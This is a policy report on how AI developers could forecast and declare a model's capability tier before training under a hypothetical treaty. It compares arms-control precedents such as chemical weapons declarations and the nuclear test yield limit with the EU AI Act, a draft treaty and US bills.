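# Predicting an AI model's capability tier before training, for advance declaration under a treaty

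## What would a developer declare before training, and why is a forecast needed?

Before starting to train a new model, an AI developer would submit an advance declaration to an international body, describing the planned training run and naming the capability tier it expects the model to reach. The treaty would define each tier by what a model can do and attach duties to it. No such treaty is in force. The idea of advance declaration comes from arms control, where states notify each other of planned tests and chemical production.

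AI fits the pattern awkwardly because a developer planning a training run knows how much computing it will pay for but has to guess how capable the resulting model will be. A state planning a missile test already knows which missile it will fire.

### What the developer knows on the first day

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process that adjusts them. "Training run" here means the whole process, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data from a huge collection of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, says this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. In post-training, the developer turns the result into a useful assistant or agent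 by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. After the run, the developer adds tools and other software to the model and deploys the whole system.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the run that produces a named model as the end of a long search. Companies first run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. So by the time a developer could declare a run, it has results from many smaller models on which to base a forecast.

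It also has a plan. The developer has chosen the site, the chips and the dates, the size of the model and the amount of data. From the last two anyone can work out the training compute, which people in the field count in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The usual approximation, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) use in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, is

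C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six consists of two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

The formula works well for Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. It gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), gives a more careful estimate of 6.74 × 10^24, about 7 percent higher. The report also gives a realistic duration of about 90 days on 4,096 chips. A team could write down nearly all of these figures in advance. The largest runs are much bigger. A summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of computing, lists Grok 4 as the largest known, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that frontier training compute grows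 about fivefold a year.

Post-training compute is harder to plan. During reinforcement learning the model writes many answers to each problem, and the compute needed depends on how much it writes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass to generate the tokens, one pass over them by a reference copy of the model, and the ordinary training computation. With two operations per parameter for each pass and six for training, the total is about ten per parameter per token. But developers can't know exactly how long the answers will be until the model starts writing them. They also tend to alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, as Bengio and colleagues describe, so the post-training figure in a declaration would be closer to a compute budget than to a schedule.

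Even if a developer handed over its full plan, including all its code and training data, the treaty body would still not know what the finished model could do. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict "even with full information about the training setup".

### An example with three tiers

The examples in this report use an invented list with three tiers. A real one would need much more exact wording.

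| Tier | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives little help with serious harm beyond what a search engine offers | File a notice; run standard tests on the finished model |
| 2 | Gives real help to a moderately skilled attacker, for example by writing working attacks on common software | Give 60 days' notice; protect the weights against criminal groups; admit outside testers before release |
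| 3 | Carries out such attacks on well-defended targets by itself, or does most of the work of an AI research team | Give 180 days' notice; protect the weights against foreign intelligence services; host inspectors from the first day; consult other states, which may object |

The security duties roughly follow a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. According to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a developer at the third level can probably hold off crime syndicates, but protection against a state requires security at the top of the scale.

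Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use something similar to treaty tiers. Each has a safety framework with capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one triggers stronger security and stricter controls on its use, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. To check whether a model has crossed a threshold, testers rely largely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A treaty's tiers would presumably also be based on benchmark scores, along with trials by human experts.

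In the example, the notice period grows with the tier, so the developer must predict the tier of the most dangerous models furthest in advance.

### What early notice is for

A forecast is needed because testing a model after training may be too late. Belfield writes that people often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after release, and by then it may have caused harm or someone may have stolen it.

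Theft is the most pressing of these problems, because there is something to steal long before the run ends. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on an open language model, describes saving several during one stage of training and using them both for testing and as starting points for later stages. A thief could also use them as starting points. Protection against a foreign intelligence service takes time to build, and a model that will need it must have it while training is still under way.

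A recent case gives some idea of the time involved. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing the frontier to projects that included alignment. No treaty required the delay, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company decided before the run began that the next generation called for a higher standard than it then met. A declared tier would oblige every developer to make that kind of decision before training.

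Inspectors also need lead time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, calculates that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of that size in a month, each using the site's full capacity for about a day and a third. Companies mostly use such capacity for bigger runs, so frontier runs remain long. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, a length beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. But a run that is large by a treaty's standards and modest by the industry's could finish before inspectors arrive if the treaty body heard of it only on the day it started.

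A declaration before training also gives other states time to object. A government can ask for changes or a delay, and the developer loses some time. After training, the developer has spent the money and holds the weights. It can promise to delete them, but nobody outside can be sure that it kept no copy.

### Event, input and outcome

A developer could put three different kinds of statement in a declaration:

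- An event: a training run will start at this site on 1 March.
- An input: the run will use 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
- An outcome: the finished model will be in Tier 2.

Events and inputs depend on the developer's plans. The developer decides when to start training and how long to run the chips, so it can make its declaration come true, or correct it if the plans change. Inspectors can also check the declaration, because the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run set an upper limit on the FLOP.

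A developer has less control over the outcome than over events or inputs. It can influence a model's tier by its choice of data or by stopping training early, but it cannot choose the tier as it chooses a starting date. It has to predict the tier, and inspectors cannot check the prediction until the model exists and can be tested. An honest and competent developer can therefore file a declaration of outcome that turns out to be false. A large unreported departure from a declared event or input is much more likely to be somebody's fault.

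A treaty that required developers to declare only inputs would therefore be easier to run, and most proposals take this approach. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set their limits in FLOP. They say they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy.

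*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which generally supports compute limits, calls them simple and clean but imprecise. Bengio and colleagues give an example. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. A treaty that ranked models by compute would have put those two in the wrong order. A fixed compute limit also becomes outdated. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. Over three years that compounds to a factor of between 8 and 216, a range so wide that it is hard to predict what a FLOP limit written today will allow by then. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that much of the danger will probably come from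 post-training or from heavy use of existing models, neither of which is restricted by a limit on pretraining compute.

There is a case for declaring outcomes, and some proposals already define their aim that way. For example, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. Applying such a rule before training requires a forecast of whether the planned model will exceed that level.

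Developers want such forecasts for their own reasons. Schaeffer and colleagues quote OpenAI's remark that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. The main forecasting tool is the scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its compute, size or data. The developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their results and extends it to the size of the planned run.

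The curve is best at predicting loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting its data, where lower is better. Loss is usually defined as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. During the stage of training mentioned above, EngGPT2's loss fell from about 0.82 to 0.74, which on that definition means the typical probability it gave to the right token rose from about 44 to 48 percent. It would be hard to tell from those two numbers whether the model had become any better at chemistry, let alone whether it had changed tier. To get from planned compute to a tier, a forecaster has to predict the loss, then the benchmark scores that go with that loss, and then the tier that goes with those scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found the first step far more reliable than the second.

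### Too low or too high

A declared tier can miss in two directions, and different people pay.

Suppose a developer declares Tier 1 and the model turns out to be in Tier 3. For months, only ordinary company security has protected the weights, no inspector has visited, and no other government has had a chance to object. The developer may bear some of the risk, since its most valuable asset could be stolen. But most of the risk falls on the other parties to the treaty and on anyone who could be hurt if the model is stolen or misused. These people had no part in the forecast, and they may not learn it was wrong until someone tests the model.

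If the developer declares Tier 3 but gets a Tier 1 model, it has paid for protection it did not need and waited half a year to begin, which is a long delay in this industry. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in the passage of his essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The treaty body also has fewer inspectors available for dangerous runs while some are posted to a harmless one. Belfield wants oversight in proportion to risk so that it does not needlessly catch and slow low-risk runs.

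The developer makes the forecast and bears most of the consequences if it is too high, but only some of them if it is too low. That is a reason to expect developers to declare the lower tier in doubtful cases, even when they are honest. Since honest forecasts can also be wrong, a declaration that turns out too low does not by itself prove bad faith.

One partial remedy is to set the thresholds low. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), on reporting rules for a single government-led project, recommends that the duty to report a capability begin below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. With the same margin in a treaty, a model could turn out somewhat stronger than its developer expected and still have adequate protection. However, developers whose models fall inside the margin would have heavier duties than their models require.

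## How have arms agreements handled declarations about the future?

States have declared their plans under arms agreements for decades, and their experience shows how such declarations go wrong and what governments do about it. Two agreements are most useful for AI. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare the chemicals their industries expect to make the following year. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of nuclear tests, so bomb designers had to predict how big each explosion would be.

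Missile-launch notices are simpler than either. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before any launch of a strategic ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. Neither country promises that its missile will work, so a notice is still accurate if the missile explodes on the pad. This is enough to keep a test from looking like an attack, which is the purpose of the notice. Other governments would learn almost nothing about an AI model from a similar notice for a training run.

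### Next year's chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. It bans chemical weapons, but it can't ban all their ingredients, because industry uses many of them in large amounts. Instead it sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds nerve agents and other substances with hardly any use outside weapons, Schedule 3 holds bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, and Schedule 2 falls in between. (The numbering runs the opposite way from the example tiers, where Tier 1 is the mildest.)

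Governments file their declarations with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that implements the treaty. A state may make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for purposes such as medical research. If it does, it must declare its projected activities and anticipated production at least 90 days before the year begins (OPCW, *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production*, 2025). Each state may have one small-scale facility for this work. To open another, for example to make pharmaceuticals, it must describe the new site at least 180 days before operations begin (OPCW, 2020), the same notice that Tier 3 requires in the example.

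Declarations for Schedules 2 and 3 are due 60 days before the year begins, and only sites above a certain size have to make them. The Schedule 2 amounts below come from the treaty text, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces in *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The Schedule 3 amounts come from *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), the UK government's instructions to British companies for filling in the forms.

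| Chemicals | Site declares its plans above (per year) | Inspectors may visit routinely above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Because the two levels are far apart, most forecasting errors don't change a site's duties. Only errors in forecasts near one of the levels can. A site that expects to make 60 tonnes of phosgene but makes 100 has to declare either way, and inspectors have no routine right to visit at either amount.

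Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site that exceeded a threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals in any of the previous three years stays under the rules whatever it expects to do next year. A company therefore can't escape inspection by forecasting low activity after a busy year. An AI treaty could similarly presume that a developer's next model will be at least as capable as its last.

A Schedule 2 declaration gives the amount of each chemical that the site is expected to produce, process or consume, the expected time periods, and the purpose. It also gives the production capacity of each plant, which limits how much the site could make, much as the number of chips in a data center limits FLOP.

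These forecasts are not expected to be exact. The UK government tells companies that predicting the coming year "may be an extremely difficult task", and the treaty allows predictions to be corrected during the year. If a site plans further work after the annual declaration, the state must declare it at least five days before the work starts. The treaty text on acts.co.za, a South African legal site, uses the same wording for Schedule 3. Britain asks its companies for ten days' notice.

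The British list of changes that call for a new declaration includes an additional chemical, a new purpose, any increase that takes a Schedule 3 plant across an inspection level, and any "significant increase" in expected production. The list also has a catch-all for changed plans, but the only changes in quantity it spells out are increases, which suggests that producing less than forecast is of little concern. Under British law, a company commits an offence if it misses the deadline without a reasonable excuse or *knowingly* gives false information, so a sincere forecast that turns out wrong is not an offence.

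The OPCW can later check the forecast in two ways. Inspectors who visit a Schedule 2 site, with as little as 48 hours' notice, compare its records with the declared production levels and take samples to look for undeclared chemicals. Each state also files a second declaration, on past activities, within 90 days of the end of the year. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act annual report 2025* describes the two declarations as a pair, one for the coming year and one for the year just ended. For 2025, states had to submit their Schedule 2 and 3 forecasts by 1 November 2024 and their reports of actual activity by 31 March 2026, about 17 months later.

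Most states file their forecasts on time. For 2026, 21 of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities met the deadline of 2 October 2025. Finland, Serbia and Belgium were late, the slowest by about five weeks, according to the dates in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). For Schedules 2 and 3, 35 of the 37 states with something to declare were on time, and Belgium and Türkiye were a few days late. The year before, 91 percent were on time for Schedule 1 and 95 percent for Schedules 2 and 3, according to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025).

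States are late more often with reports on past activities than with forecasts. Only 77 percent of the 88 states that reported on 2023 did so by the deadline. This may be because of which states file, rather than because forecasting is easier. More than twice as many states file reports on the past as file forecasts, and many of them have no Schedule 1, 2 or 3 plants and presumably have small offices. These figures measure only punctuality, and a declaration filed on time can still be very inaccurate.

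The system works even when forecasts are wrong because plant managers control how much they produce. A manager who has declared 150 tonnes can stop there, or send in the form before making 250. A developer also controls its training compute and could file an amendment five days before exceeding the declared figure, so the chemical rules would need little change to cover declarations of compute.

These rules are much less suited to declaring a model's tier. The five-day rule works only if a company knows about a change before it happens. A developer that expected a Tier 2 model may discover only through testing that the model has already reached Tier 3.

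### The 150-kiloton limit

Bomb designers were in a position closer to the AI developer's. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons of TNT, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Science played little part in the choice of the 150-kiloton limit. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and before the Soviet side could answer, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored a limit at any of these three levels. Van der Vink and Paine think the negotiators most likely chose 150 because it disrupted the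 American weapons program least.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the actual yield of an explosion, but designers had to choose a design beforehand and could not predict its yield exactly. The Soviet Union raised the problem in the spring of 1974, before the signing, and suggested some kind of understanding about "mistakes". The two governments discussed it that autumn and again in 1976. FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a short history of the agreement, gives the text of the resulting understanding, which people in the field came to call the "whoops" clause. Both sides would make every effort to comply, but because predictions of yield were uncertain, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States added that it would review every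 breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to get around the treaty.

The clause does not define how big a slight breach is, and this was deliberate, at least on the American side. In 1976 Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, instructed the secretaries of state and defense that the American ambassador should confirm the understanding with the Soviet government without committing the United States to any permissible size of breach (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*). Agreeing that 10 percent was slight, for example, would have given designers a new limit of 165 kilotons.

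Scowcroft also wrote that the United States would go on testing at design yields up to 150 kilotons, which left no margin. If a bomb's actual yield is as likely to be above its design yield as below it, half of all bombs designed for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed that figure. In the same memorandum, he therefore asked for measures to make this less likely.

A country can make breaches less likely by designing its bombs for yields below the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that actual yields follow a bell curve around the design yield, with a standard deviation of 10 percent. A bomb designed for 136 kilotons then has about a one-in-six chance of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. A country that fired ten such bombs a year would expect one or two breaches, which is what the clause allowed. The more accurately designers could predict yields, the closer to the limit they could aim.

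### The quarrel over a factor of two

The clause dealt with errors of prediction, but errors of measurement caused the trouble, because each government had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from a distance.

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and stations in other countries record them. Seismologists average the readings into a magnitude and convert the magnitude into a yield. Van der Vink and Paine give the general formula as

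M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants fitted to past explosions of known size. Because the formula contains the logarithm of the yield, an error in magnitude multiplies or divides the estimated yield instead of adding to it. That is why experts spoke of uncertainty by a factor.

American estimates of Soviet test yields were said to have an uncertainty factor of two. This meant that if the Soviet Union carried out many 150-kiloton tests, 95 percent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half would fall between 118 and 190.

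Part of this error was random and part was systematic. The Americans had fitted their constants mostly to their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and solid, so the same bomb sends out stronger waves there. The bias correction was meant to account for this difference, which the Americans had known for years was important. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

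When both countries began observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, the US Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests reported yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific panel unanimously agreed that the yield estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data supported, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet bomb. As a result, legal tests near the limit would often look illegal, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

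The evidence for those charges was weak. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reports that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. All the estimates for both countries fell within the scatter expected from tests at or below 150 kilotons. The study supports van der Vink and Paine on this technical point, though they are not neutral, since their article blames opponents of a complete test ban for misusing the uncertainty.

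Officials also misdescribed what the factor of two meant. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300, as if the Soviet Union could choose to test anywhere in that range. But a government planning to cheat cannot choose the measurement error, and a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. On the same bell curve, a 200-kiloton test would have about one chance in five of appearing legal, and two such tests would both appear legal only about 4 percent of the time.

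Seismologists knew how to shrink the uncertainty. If several independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the factor for Z of them combined is

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

so with K = 2, two methods give about 1.6 and three give 1.5. Averaging reduces only random error, though. To remove the bias, the Americans needed the true yields of some Soviet explosions, and the 1974 treaty provided for both sides to exchange such data once they ratified it. They did not ratify it for years, and the exchange took place only in June 1988. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that calibration of this kind, together with the newer methods, could bring the factor down to about 1.3.

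The Reagan administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable indicates the yield. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans use it on an American bomb. It measured 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. American officials insisted that the test had been legal, and the Soviet press backed them, reporting that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The two results were compatible, since a 140-kiloton bomb can easily read 163 with an uncertainty factor of 1.3.

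The treaty finally entered into force in December 1990 with new verification rules. According to FAS, these provided for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and CORRTEX-type measurement of those above 50. They are the nearest thing in arms control to an advance declaration of tier, because the testing state predicts the yield and that prediction determines how much scrutiny it must accept.

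### How far the parallel with AI goes

By 1990 bomb designers had extensive experience on which to base predictions. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 500 underground explosions between them in the 14 years before ratification. They had also tested well above the 150-kiloton limit. The treaty's delayed start gave both sides almost two years to test freely, and the Americans, at least, used that time to fire prototypes at roughly two to seven times the limit. (An AI treaty with a delayed start would invite the same rush.) A designer working on a 140-kiloton bomb therefore had data from both larger and smaller explosions, along with a physical theory of how they worked.

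A frontier AI developer has plenty of data from smaller models, but training runs grow so fast that the next large one is usually bigger than any used to fit the scaling curve. The curve is also a fit to past results, with much less theory behind it than a bomb designer had. Developers some distance behind the leaders can predict more reliably, because others have already trained models of the size they are planning. They could predict a tier much as a bomb designer predicted a yield, provided the leaders shared their results and the methods had not changed too much since.

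Yield is also a single number, while a tier in the example depends on several abilities, including attacking software and doing AI research. A forecast could be right about one ability and wrong about another. The treaty would have to assign the model's tier by its most dangerous ability, so the developer would need to forecast each ability well enough.

Testers can measure an AI model's capabilities after training, much as seismologists measured the yield of nuclear tests. They can also give the model the same task a thousand times to average out random error, which is impossible with a bomb. But they need the developer to give them access, unlike the American seismologists who could measure a Soviet bomb from Norway. The result also depends on how hard the testers work to bring out the model's best performance. And a model can gain abilities later from new tools or further training, while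 a bomb's yield is fixed once it explodes.

Two governments argued for more than a decade about one physical quantity, so governments will argue about benchmark scores too. The remedy came late for nuclear tests but would be easy to apply early for AI. Before the first dispute over a model, each side's testers could try their methods on a few existing models whose abilities are already well known and check whether their results agree.

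The whoops clause was tolerable because a small breach mattered little, and that may be the hardest condition for an AI treaty to meet. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor of two because they judged that any single test that slipped through would bring the Soviet Union little military advantage. A bomb of 160 kilotons is not much more useful than one of 150. Declaring a model as Tier 1 when it turns out to be in Tier 3 is a far more serious error, and a tolerance clause for AI would need some way to distinguish it from a slight miss.

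## What do current AI rules and treaty proposals require before a run begins?

The European Union already requires developers to report very large training runs, and a draft treaty from November 2025 would require a report and permission. The EU rules and the draft treaty both use training compute to decide which runs they cover, and neither requires developers to predict what a model will be able to do. Most duties in current US bills begin when a model is ready for use.

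The table compares the EU rule, the draft treaty and the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, one of three major AI bills in Congress.

| | EU AI Act | Draft treaty | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies above | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP, with a ban above 10^24 | 10^26 FLOP |
| Developer reports | Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of knowing that it will | Before training starts | Before or at deployment |
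| Content of the report | Evidence that the model meets the condition | All code, all data and estimated FLOP | Capabilities, uses and risks of the finished model |
| Permission to train | Not needed | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | Not needed |

### The EU's two-week clock

The EU's AI Act places extra duties, such as safety testing and protection against theft, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Training compute for Apertus, the Swiss model, was about a third below that threshold, while Grok 4's was about 50 times the threshold.

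Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The second trigger makes notice before training possible. Developers have to reserve chips long in advance, so they usually know early on that a run will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines tell them to estimate the compute before they start a large pretraining run.

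The two-week notice period therefore starts on the day the developer knows, regardless of when training begins. Suppose a company settles the size of a run on 1 March and so must notify the Commission by 15 March. If training begins on 1 September, the Commission has at least five and a half months' warning. If training begins on 3 March, the notice can arrive twelve days into the run and still be on time. To leave time for sending inspectors or improving security, a treaty's deadline would have to fall a set period before training starts, as deadlines under the chemical weapons rules fall a set period before the year starts.

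A company that ignored the guidelines and waited until it had used 10^25 FLOP would gain little time. A run of Grok 4's size, spread evenly over 100 days, would reach that threshold at the end of day 2, so the notice would be due by day 16.

The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before it trains, and its notice has to show only that the model meets the condition. The Act has a single class for models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company whose last model was far over that threshold can file much the same notice for the next one, however much more capable it expects that model to be.

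When a developer files its notice, it may argue that its model's "specific characteristics" make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If it files before training, it has no model to test, so it would have to argue from its plans and the results of smaller models. A capability forecast could then have legal effect, but only to move a model out of the stricter class. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject the argument if the evidence is insufficient.

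The Commission can also place a model in the stricter class on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This is useful for a model that proves dangerous despite modest compute, but usually only after someone has seen what the model can do. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### Permission from two governments

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much stricter. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article IV of their draft does not restrict training runs below 10^22 FLOP, bans those above 10^24, and requires supervision for runs in between. The draft separately bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, aimed at models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Many of these models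 have public weights that nobody can recall, but governments could still stop people from substantially improving the models.

These limits are very low by current standards. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week at full speed. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal under the draft. Scher and colleagues call their limits best guesses. They set them low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute.

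Before a supervised run begins, the state responsible must report it to the treaty's technical body and provide all the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The technical body also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training without asking again.

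The draft sets no notice period, but inspectors still get time because the run cannot start until both sides have signed. It also sets no deadline for the inspectors, so either government could delay a rival's run for months by being slow.

Once training is under way, the technical body can ask for checkpoints. If monitoring turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. Capability therefore matters from the first checkpoint, although the developer never had to predict it. Article IV does not define "worrisome", so a developer could not tell at the start which test result would stop its run. An agreed list of tiers would help. If the developer had declared Tier 1 and a checkpoint showed Tier 2 abilities, both sides would know that the model had exceeded its declared tier.

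Under the draft treaty, a developer that breaks the Article IV limits without authorization is presumed to have been trying to build superintelligence. This is nearly the opposite of the "whoops" clause for nuclear tests. The presumption is harsh but workable for compute, since a developer can stop its chips before reaching a limit. If it also applied to capability, developers who made honest forecasting errors would be presumed guilty too.

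### Raising the limit also takes a forecast

A treaty based on compute still leaves some need for capability forecasts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a cap like the one in the draft treaty and considers when governments should relax it. Progress would continue under the cap because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. The cap would also be temporary, since governments would want the benefits of larger models once they thought the risks were under control.

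Finke recommends a fixed initial period in which a new organization would work out the conditions for developing AI safely. Governments would apply those conditions when the period ended. Finke ranks accuracy first among the properties the conditions should have, meaning that they should track whether the risk has fallen. Respect for national sovereignty comes second, and ease of verification third.

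Accuracy would be difficult. To raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, governments would need to estimate what models trained in that range could do with the methods available at the time. The cap would have prevented anyone from training such models, and older models that exceeded it before the treaty would be a poor guide to what newer methods could produce. Governments would be making the same kind of forecast as a developer declaring a tier, but once for a whole class of future models.

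Finke does set a specific notice period, four months, but it applies to leaving the treaty. That is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. If the period were much longer, a country outside the treaty could build the computing power to catch up while a signatory was still bound by the cap. Governments could set notice periods for training runs in a similar way, based on how long it takes to complete whatever must happen before the run, such as a security upgrade or the arrival of inspectors.

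### American bills start later

Most American rules apply after a training run has begun. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). One federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would require a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds this requirement largely in line with the state laws.

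A White House executive order of 2 June 2026 states that its provisions create no mandatory licensing or "preclearance" for developing or releasing models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the White House, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to a licensing regime anyway.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the clearest example of a rule that can apply once a training run begins but doesn't require anyone to announce the run. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "frontier developer" to include a company that has "initiated the training" of a model above 10^26 FLOP, so a company can come under the law on the first day of a run. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no duty to give notice before that day. Large developers must register with the government and publish a safety framework,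 and every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model.

Even the safety framework may not be due until after a run begins. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after the law has been in force for a year has 90 days to publish one, about as long as OpenAI took to train GPT-4. The bill's tiers sort companies by revenue and spending, and the top tier covers those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A company in that tier has the same duties whether its next model is a modest update or a large advance.

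The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. In principle, the Secretary could use this power to stop a training run, but would first have to know about the run and find that the risk was imminent, which would be hard to show for a model that nobody had tested.

Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger proposals appeared in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Testing before internal use improves on testing before release, because a company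 may use a model for months before selling it, but it still happens after training.

One power in the SAFE draft could apply earlier in development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Unlike a bound on inputs, a bound on capability growth would require a capability forecast to check before training. If a company promised that its next model would complete software tasks no more than twice as long as its last model could, but had no forecast, it could only test checkpoints during training and stop if the model improved too fast.

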